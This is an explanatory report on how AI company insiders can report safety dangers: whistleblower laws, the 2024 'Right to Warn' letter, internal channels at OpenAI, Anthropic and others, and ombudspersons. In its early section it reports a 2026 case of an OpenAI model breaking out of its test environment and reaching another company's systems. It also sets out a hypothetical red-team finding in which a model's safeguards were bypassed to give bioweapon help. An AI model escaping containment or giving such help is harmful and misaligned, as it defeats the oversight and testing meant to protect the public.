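# Reporting channels and recipients for AI whistleblowers

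## What is a reporting channel, and why does it matter who receives the report?

Whistleblowing is when someone who works for or with an organisation reports wrongdoing or danger inside it. The recipient is the person or body that receives the report. A reporting channel is a way to send the report and get answers back, such as a telephone hotline, an encrypted inbox or a named officer. Many countries forbid employers to punish people for reporting, but usually only if the law covers both the subject of the report and its recipient. A report that meets those conditions is called a protected disclosure.

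Reporting channels matter in the AI industry because most of the information needed to understand a dangerous system stays inside a few companies. The developer of a new model chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how much to publish. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why governments struggle to keep up, including the pace of progress, the opacity of the models and a shortage of technical staff in public agencies. Employees can see what officials cannot, but whether they tell anyone depends a good deal on who would receive the report.

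### A tester with ten days

Suppose a safety tester works at a large AI developer in California. While testing the company's next model, the tester's team bypassed its safeguards and got substantial help with making a biological weapon. The summary sent to executives describes the finding as minor, which the tester believes understates the results. The company plans to release the model in ten days.

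The company has not clearly broken any law. It has published nothing about this model yet, so it has made no false public statement. Its published safety framework is too vague to tell whether the release complies. The tester may also be wrong, since colleagues could find the same results ambiguous.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles one in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, in which a developer releases a model despite such a finding and a safety tester wants to alert the government. It also resembles a real incident from 2026. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear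 whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned a government body.

### Four choices in one law

A whistleblower law determines who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what the recipient must then do. Generous rules on one of these points do not make up for narrow rules on another.

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code § 1102.5, is a good example because most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. It covers employees but not contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often use contractors to probe their models for weaknesses. An employee may report anything they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. They may report it to any government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct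 the problem. Our tester is an employee and could go to any of these recipients, but has no clear violation to report, so the statute probably does not help.

In some states, including New York and Illinois, a report of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety can qualify for protection even if the employer has broken no law. Federal law has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, only laws for particular industries, including railways, food, aviation and nuclear power.

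California narrowed its own gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 protects reports about dangers that break no law, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk and the reporter is a covered employee. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most powerful kind) will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. One of the listed ways is providing expert-level help with a biological weapon. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds that definition unclear at the edges but thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, which would include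 the tester.

Recipients' own duties tend to get less attention than the other three choices. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. Such a referral comes with no promise of a decision by a given date. The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states have written into their national rules, sets deadlines for responding to a report. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for people in AI, a company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. On the tester's timetable, the acknowledgement could arrive three days before the release and the feedback about eleven weeks after it.

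### What the choice of recipient decides

Two things turn on who receives the report. One is whether the law protects the person who made it.

Suppose that the tester is a covered employee and has reasonable cause for the belief. SB 53 then protects a report to the state Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the tester, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the tester sends the same pages to a journalist, that protection falls away. On a plain reading of the list it also falls away if the tester writes to California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their own reports of critical safety incidents to that very office. (A report of an actual violation could go there, because § 1102.5 covers any government agency.)

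Protection under trade secret law also depends on who receives the report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press or, on its face, reports of a danger that breaks no law. A tester who gives the Attorney General detailed test records about such a danger might therefore be protected against dismissal but still worry about a trade secrets claim. Wilson and colleagues think such fears are often exaggerated, because a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret at all, and a reporter can often describe the danger without revealing how the company trains its models.

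Whether anyone acts on a report also depends on who receives it, and here the tester's protected options look weak. LawAI concludes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. By contrast, an airline employee with a safety concern is protected when reporting it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which has technical staff and can investigate, enforce its own regulations and impose sanctions.

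A recipient may also have the power to act on a report but offer the reporter little protection. A senior executive could postpone the release in an afternoon, but may also be the person who approved the summary. Going to a newspaper might embarrass the company into a delay, but weaken the tester's legal position. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that going anonymously to journalists "might be the most effective approach" for urgent and significant concerns, but preferred a more structured channel if one existed. Another had not known of any government channel. These few remarks don't show how common such views are, but they do show that a recipient is of little use if employees don't know about it or don't trust it.

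LawAI's design guide proposes a formal reporting process, either a hotline or a designated government office. This would give employees an obvious place to go and some assurance that their information would reach the body best equipped to deal with it. Companies would also benefit, because an office with secure procedures is less likely to leak their secrets.

### Inside or outside, anonymous or confidential

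An internal channel is run by or for the company that the report concerns. An external channel is run by a public authority or a legislature. Public disclosure, usually through the press, is separate from both and generally has the narrowest protection.

The people who receive an internal report understand the system, may be able to fix the problem quickly, and already have access to the confidential material. But the company is then judging itself, under commercial pressure and with a launch date set. An external recipient is more independent but usually starts with less knowledge, and in the tester's case would have ten days to acquire it.

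Reports also differ in whether the recipient knows who made them. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but must not tell others. People often use the two words interchangeably, but they involve different kinds of trust. With an anonymous report, the tester relies on the technology and on not giving themselves away through the details. If only five people saw the raw results, an accurate account of them may identify its author fairly well, however secure the software is. With a confidential report, the tester relies on the recipient's discretion, and the recipient can call back to ask how the team ran the trials and judge how far to believe the answers. An anonymous channel can allow some of this if it carries messages both ways.

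The laws differ on whether reporting channels must offer anonymity or confidentiality. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. The EU Directive requires recipients to keep the reporter's identity confidential, but Koivula and Koch note that not every national authority accepts anonymous reports.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The debate about where AI insiders should take their concerns grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2024 it emerged that the company had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it or else lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms after press coverage.

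On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, two came from Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They added that ordinary whistleblower law was little use to them because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

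They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or hold back vested pay to punish such criticism.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process by which current and former employees can raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees take concerns to any of those recipients or to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
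4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process for reporting to the board, regulators and the independent organisation exists, employees should use it first. Until then, employees should stay free to go to the public. Public disclosure is thus a fallback, which companies and governments can make less necessary by creating such a process. The letter does not specify who would judge whether a process is adequate, which is an awkward omission because the companies themselves were to make the commitments.

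No such process existed in the summer of 2024, and that July OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Because the SEC regulates American financial markets, they had to present a safety concern as a wrong done to investors. According to Wilson and colleagues, the complaint treated the company's failure to keep its public safety commitments as a form of securities fraud. By that logic, employees of a company that had made no such commitments would have had nothing to report to the SEC.

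### Three lists of recipients

Legislators have since drawn up their own lists. SB 53 and the EU Directive are law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees for catastrophic risk; any employee for violations of law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Anyone who learned of the matter through work, including contractors, suppliers and job applicants |
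| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of law, including SB 53 | Violations of federal law; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that expose advanced AI to theft | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior; another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct; an anonymous process at large developers | A supervisor; another person at the company with authority to investigate or act | An internal channel, compulsory from 50 employees |
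| Public authorities | The state Attorney General; a federal authority; for violations of law, any government agency | The US Attorney General; regulators; law enforcement agencies | Authorities that each member state designates |
| Legislators | Not named | Any member or committee of Congress | Not named |
| The public | Not named | Not named | Only under set conditions |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending | In force; has expressly covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

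None of the three includes the independent expert organisation that the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted. The federal list is otherwise the broadest of the American ones, and Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, calls its range of recipients "very broad". She objects, though, that the bill does not expressly cover a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, see further gaps for outside evaluators hired to test models and for employees who report violations of state AI law. The bill would still be a clear improvement for the tester, who could go to a regulator or any member of Congress about an inadequate response to a substantial and specific danger, with no threshold of 50 casualties.

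The bill has moved slowly. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, still listed the referral as the latest action. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. It was still unclear whether the final act would include the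 amendment.

A rival text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, began as a bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, has its own whistleblower protections. The House has also been slow with AI legislation. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven had reached the floor.

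Europe has a law, but it is applied unevenly. Every member state had adopted national rules by July 2025, and in 2024 the European Commission found shortcomings in several of them. A tester with a European contract would have to present the understated results as a suspected breach of the AI Act, for example of the duties it places on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces those duties. Koivula and Koch, writing before the Directive expressly covered the AI Act, expected that employees could probably report directly to EU bodies but would get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to the EU.

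## How should a channel inside an AI company work?

The tester may want to report inside the company before going to an attorney general or a European regulator, because the people who could postpone the release work there. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to give staff like the tester an anonymous way to reach those people. Whether this channel is worth using depends on how the company handles the reports it receives.

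### From intake to the board

At intake, the tester describes the problem through a web form or a telephone line. A good form includes an early question about deadlines, so that a report about a release in ten days doesn't wait behind a complaint about expenses. If the tester stays anonymous, they also need a way to return to the report, such as a case number and a password, so that the recipient can ask them questions.

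Next, the tester receives a short acknowledgement confirming which team has the report. That team then checks for conflicts of interest. The tester is accusing whoever wrote the summary for executives, and possibly the executive who approved it. Neither of them, nor anyone who works under them, should handle the report.

Choosing an investigator is harder in an AI company than in most companies. The investigator may have to read the raw results of a biological weapons test and judge whether "minor" was a fair description, and the people best able to do that probably ran the test or work near those who did. The company can consult its own experts without revealing who raised the concern, or it can hire an outside expert. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several developers how they handle this. OpenAI said its investigators could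 consult internal experts in confidence. Google DeepMind said its investigators could do the same, had their own AI experts, and could pay for outside ones without management's approval.

During fact-finding, the investigator collects the test logs and the drafts of the summary, then interviews people. It makes sense to copy the records before anyone knows about the inquiry. Interviews can expose the reporter, because calling in only the few people who saw the raw results more or less tells the team where the report came from.

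The company then has to decide whether somebody misled the executives, which could take weeks to establish, and whether to go ahead with the release in the meantime. Someone has to make the second decision within ten days, on incomplete evidence. A procedure designed for fraud or harassment usually ends in a finding about a person's conduct. The channel also has to get a safety report to whoever controls the launch before it happens.

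Feedback is partly a courtesy to the tester, and it helps them judge whether they need to take the matter outside the company. The board should also hear about reports and the responses to them, so that directors can notice patterns such as several reports about the same team.

### What California requires

SB 53's rules on internal channels apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both tests, though others have probably joined it since.

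Such a company must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports, according to the text of Labor Code § 1107.1 on FindLaw. A covered employee may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The company then has two further duties:

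- Every month, it must update the reporter on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

To send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter, a company needs a channel that carries messages both ways, so a simple drop box would not comply with the first duty. Read literally, the exception for accused officers lets the company withhold the report from an accused executive but does not require it to.

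This schedule is too slow for the tester. The first monthly update could arrive about three weeks after the release, and the board might not hear of the report until the end of the quarter. A company could move faster, but the statute doesn't require it to.

The statute also does not define "reasonable". LawAI notes that the company's own lawyers, or an executive who might be the subject of a report, could run the process, and that SB 53 has no rules on confidentiality within it. The law also sets no deadline for acknowledging a report, requires no conflict check, and provides no standard of expertise for investigators and no right of appeal. One company might comply by setting up a trained team that answers to the board, while another might argue that a web form read by its general counsel is enough. Until a court or the legislature clarifies the requirement, companies' own policies are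 the best guide to what employees will get.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). It published a three-page whistleblowing policy that October, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a thirteen-page one on 12 January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still reviewing that version when its research closed in June.

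OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They may raise concerns with a manager, HR, Legal or Compliance, or use the Integrity Line, which the Compliance team manages. The line accepts written and spoken reports and lets Compliance correspond with anonymous reporters. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would reveal a reporter's identity.

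The next steps depend on the kind of report. OpenAI sets out a full procedure for reports of misconduct, which broadly means breaking the law or company policy. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. After discussing the findings with HR and others who need to know, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The reporter should get an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and be told when the matter is closed. In some cases, including retaliation and harassment, the company may check on the reporter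 30 to 45 days later.

OpenAI handles "AI Safety Concerns" differently. Compliance reviews them with subject-matter experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If not, it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It explains that people can disagree about such concerns in good faith, and that judging them takes a lot of context, so ordinary research and launch discussions are often the best place for them.

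The tester complains that executives are about to approve a release based on a misleading summary. A review of whether decision makers have enough information might correct that sooner than an inquiry into who was to blame, and it can be escalated as far as a board committee.

But the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended, but gives no date for either. It also doesn't mention gathering documents or interviewing witnesses in these reviews, so the experts could rely on the same summary that the tester distrusts.

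The boundary between the two procedures is also unclear. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling severe risks, as a safety concern. It lists intentional breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but a reporter can rarely tell whether a breach was intentional. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks the law, and OpenAI counts breaches of AI law as misconduct, so the same breach could fall under both procedures. Presumably Compliance would choose between them, and the choice matters a good deal to the reporter.

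The most detailed outside assessment comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to raise concerns. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy, based on the EU Directive and on Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. Legal scholars and practitioners, including the convenor of ISO 37002, the international standard for such systems, reviewed the recommendations. AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), found that the new text at least partly met eight of the 13, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. Those three concerned the role of Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the timelines. AIWI doesn't mention that the timelines belong to the misconduct procedure, so I would give OpenAI less credit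 on that point. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy before the recommendations arrived.

AIWI also found four SB 53 duties missing from OpenAI's policy: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notice to employees of their rights, and separate handling of reports about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law requires it to either way. But an employee who read only the policy wouldn't know to expect a second update a month after the first.

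### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic said that other legal violations and misconduct were covered by separate policies, which it had not published. Employees and board members could use the channel, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators too.

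Reports at Anthropic can be anonymous. They pass through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A report about the officer goes to the company's president instead.

Anthropic's design is close to the reverse of OpenAI's. At OpenAI, a report first reaches compliance staff, who have to find someone to explain the science. At Anthropic, it goes to a person who understands the science and has real influence over releases, but is also responsible for the policy the company allegedly breached. If the tester worked at Anthropic, the officer could probably understand the raw results in an hour, but might also have accepted the original summary.

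The narrow scope would be a bigger problem for the tester, because a channel for reporting breaches of a safety framework is of limited use when the company's framework is too vague to show whether the release complies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes two other internal routes, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but presents only the RSP channel as anonymous. SB 53 requires an anonymous route for reporting catastrophic dangers whether or not they breach a framework, so once the statute applies to Anthropic, the RSP channel alone can't satisfy it.

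Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute also cites a version dated 24 March. Judging by its title, the policy still covers only the RSP. The best evidence of what else changed is the institute's scores, which are out of 10 for each criterion. Between late 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic rose from 0 to 10 both for protecting the staff who handle reports and for having independent, expert investigators. It fell from 10 to 0 for protecting disclosures to the media as a last resort, and from 7 to 0 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives. Some of these changes may reflect the policy's publication in December rather than the February revision, because the earlier scores relied largely on Anthropic's answers to a survey by the institute. The fall on executives is puzzling, since the December text sent complaints about the Responsible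 Scaling Officer to the president. Perhaps the institute didn't consider the president independent enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and the Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. When a company weakens a commitment, it also narrows what its employees can report as a breach. The December policy has this weakness, which a channel that also accepted reports of danger would avoid.

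### What other developers have published

AIWI has tried to get the rest of the industry to follow. In July 2025 it launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which now has more than 35 signatories, including Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center. AIWI's *AI Companies* page sorts developers into three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses only that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people who made reports later left. OpenAI and Anthropic have reached Level 1, at least for the policies they have released, and no AI company has reached Level 2.

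Google DeepMind has no separate public whistleblowing policy. Google's public code of conduct lists places to take a concern and forbids retaliation, and the company said in a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey that several internal policies covered the rest. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 days and reach an outcome within 90, which were the strongest deadlines any respondent claimed. It also said that people who report concerns could go to senior leaders or regulators if it missed a deadline. These would be good rules, but the survey answer is the only evidence outsiders have for them.

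Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that isn't public. Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a further procedure for AI risks, covering breaches of its safety framework and substantial dangers to the public. Staff could report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The plan has a gap if a report concerns one of those two people, whom Meta would need to exclude from handling it.

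xAI says that its employees have protections when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. When the survey form asked why it kept its policy private, it left the space blank. According to its other answers, xAI accepts anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it sets no deadlines.

Companies have said little in public about why they don't publish their internal reporting policies. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, answered when the news site Transformer asked in late 2025. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder Karl Koch said that an AI company he declined to name had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. The article suggests that executives fear making their companies unmanageable or giving staff permission to release trade secrets. Those are reasons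 to be careful about what employees may disclose outside the company, but hardly reasons to hide a policy that explains how to report problems internally. AIWI points out that such policies contain no trade secrets.

### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mostly from ISO 37002, the EU Directive and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, with some additions specific to AI. The criteria fall into five groups: reporting channels, whistleblower protection, investigations, governance of the system, and AI safety provisions. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. The institute uses public documents and companies' survey answers, and gives 0 where it has no information.

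The table adds two earlier rounds from the Future of Life Institute, one from its summer 2025 scoring and one from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
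| Mistral | – | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, the institute also scored the ISO standard at 8.35. By that measure, the leading companies have improved from poor to middling in a year.

I wouldn't read much into the order of the top three. In July 2026 OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10 in late 2025, although its current policy describes such a system. Restoring the 10 would raise its overall score to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind ranks second even though it hasn't published a policy, because survey answers count as evidence. The two assessors also disagree about how OpenAI handles reports about senior executives. The institute gave it full marks, but AIWI found no separate process in the policy.

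The scores also measure what companies have written down rather than how they behave. The Future of Life Institute makes this point about Meta, which received a reasonable score but enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had published a critical memoir.

The group scores are more informative than the totals. They show that the four leading companies are better at letting people send a report than at disclosing what they do with it. In July 2026 they all got between 6 and 8 for their reporting channels and between 2 and 6 for investigations. For governance of the system, Meta got 2 and the other three got 0.

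### Lawyers, small teams and appeals

Many companies hand internal reports to their lawyers. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's, and don't have to pass a complaint to the government. Lawyers may also claim attorney-client privilege over the records of an investigation, which could deprive an employee of evidence in a later retaliation lawsuit. AIWI found no assurance in OpenAI's policy that the company would not claim privilege in this way.

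The objection is a serious one, though it has limits. A company lawyer's client is the company, not its executives, so a lawyer who believed the tester should want the board to know before the release. The conflict is sharpest when a report exposes the company itself to fines or lawsuits, since the lawyer then has a professional reason to contain it. OpenAI's move to put Compliance in charge helps somewhat, but AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior executives. An outside hotline provider doesn't settle the matter either. NAVEX can hide a caller's identity, but it hands the report to Anthropic, and Anthropic decides what to do. (The Future of Life Institute labels this kind of service an "ombudsperson channel", although an ombudsperson in the usual sense also gives neutral advice.)

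Anonymity offers little protection when only a handful of people know the facts in a report. LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who wrote many internal reports, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying. OpenAI lets all personnel use its line, but that doesn't increase the number of people who saw the tester's raw results.

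SB 53 lets a covered employee use the internal process on a good-faith belief, but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. As LawAI points out, an honest employee with thin evidence could therefore use the process properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punishes them.

Better rules could reduce the risk of exposure. In the EU appendix to its policy, OpenAI promises not to disclose a reporter's identity, or information from which others could deduce it, beyond authorised staff unless the person consents or the law requires it. The protection for identifying information is the more valuable part for a small team, where details in a report can reveal who wrote it. OpenAI could extend this commitment to California now. A company could also promise not to try to identify anonymous reporters, and have intake staff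 remove unnecessary detail before they pass a report on.

AI companies' internal channels rarely let a reporter appeal a decision. SB 53 does not require an appeal process, and AIWI found none in OpenAI's policy. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a score of 5 for appeals and every other company 0. Google DeepMind promises to escalate a report after a missed deadline, which helps a reporter who hears nothing but not one who gets a wrong answer on time.

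Companies can fairly object that a right to reargue every release decision would make some launches impossible, and OpenAI warns that not every concern "may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction". A narrower appeal would avoid most of this problem by letting the tester ask a board committee to confirm only that the people approving the release had seen the raw results. OpenAI already has a suitable committee and would only need to let people who report concerns contact it directly. Without an appeal, the tester's remaining option is to report externally, which OpenAI tells its staff they may do at any time without notifying the company first.

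### Do employees know about these channels, and trust them?

No AI company publishes figures on how its internal channel performs, and all nine in the July 2026 index scored 0 for measuring effectiveness. Anthropic came closest in December 2025, when it promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, Anthropic had earlier shared some informal information about use of the channel with METR, which evaluates AI models. Companies elsewhere commonly publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

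A low number of reports could mean that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. The study found that firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it gives companies some reason not to fear a high count. The share of anonymous reports might be a better measure of trust, because people who trust the recipient have less need to hide their identity.

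Without company data, most of the evidence about AI employees comes from AIWI's interviews and an anonymous survey. AIWI reports that a large share of the insiders it interviewed, both employees and contractors, did not know of their company's internal system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One survey respondent, who was not well informed about the company's procedures, wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

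This is weak evidence of how common such views are, because AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably warier than their colleagues. I still find the picture plausible, partly because it matches the remarks that Wilson and colleagues collected, and partly because companies that could refute it with a staff survey have not published one. People in other industries do use internal channels. Three-quarters of the award recipients in the SEC whistleblower programme's 2021 report had first raised the matter inside their company, though many later suffered for it.

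It is easier to teach employees about a channel than to get them to trust it. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, for example by displaying a notice in every workplace at all times or by sending each employee a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. A notice that goes to everyone has an advantage over voluntary training, because employees can learn how the channel works without revealing an interest in it. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when somebody took a course on internal whistleblowing.

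## Would an ombudsperson or speak-up guardian serve employees better than a hotline?

An employee who worries that a manager will notice them taking a course on whistleblowing is unlikely to start with a formal report. They may not be sure there is anything to report. The tester could be wrong about the summary, and an accusation against whoever wrote it would be hard to take back. Before using the company's hotline, the tester might want to ask somebody whether the concern is serious and what would happen if they pursued it.

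Several kinds of people offer that sort of conversation, and companies call many of them ombudspersons. They differ in whom they work for and in whether telling them something counts as telling the company.

### Four jobs that share a name

An organisational ombudsperson works inside an organisation but outside its chain of management. They hear concerns in confidence, explain the options and, if the person agrees, raise the matter informally with someone who can deal with it. They take no side and decide nothing. (Public ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints against government, do a different job, and so does the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises congressional offices.)

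Some companies, particularly in Germany, pay an outside lawyer to receive reports and call that lawyer an ombudsperson. The lawyer can pass on the substance of a report without naming the reporter. But the lawyer's client is the company, so a reporter who needs advice about a dispute with the company has to find another lawyer.

Speak-up guardians act more as supporters who help staff take a concern to the right person and then press for an answer. The operator of an outsourced hotline, such as NAVEX at Anthropic, records the report and forwards it.

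| | Works for | What they do with a concern | Does the company count as knowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational ombudsperson | The organisation, outside its management lines | Discusses options; raises it informally with permission | Generally not |
| Outside lawyer | The company, as a client | Passes it on, often without the name | Usually, because the company appointed the lawyer to receive reports |
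| Speak-up guardian | Usually the employer | Takes it to someone who can act and chases the reply | Usually, once the guardian has passed it on |
| Outsourced hotline | The company, as a customer | Records and forwards it | Yes |

The loose vocabulary makes company ratings harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's "ombudsperson" criterion is actually about outsourced hotlines. In summer 2025, OpenAI scored 3 out of 10 on it and the other six companies scored 0. A company with an excellent in-house ombudsperson could score 0 on this criterion, even though hiring a call centre could earn full marks.

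### Why telling an ombudsperson may not count as a report

The profession's main rules come from the International Ombuds Association, whose members prefer the short form "ombuds". The association has been revising them, and its *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community* (2026) sets the existing text beside the proposed one. Both rest on four principles:

- **Independence.** The ombudsperson reports to the top of the organisation, runs their own budget and has no other duties that interfere with the role.
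- **Impartiality.** They have no stake in the outcome. They promote fair procedures but do not argue anyone's case.
- **Informality.** They conduct no formal investigations and make no business or disciplinary decisions. They normally act on a person's concern only with that person's permission.
- **Confidentiality.** They protect the identity of anyone who consults them, keep no permanent records that would reveal it, and resist demands to disclose what they heard. They may make an exception for an imminent risk of serious harm.

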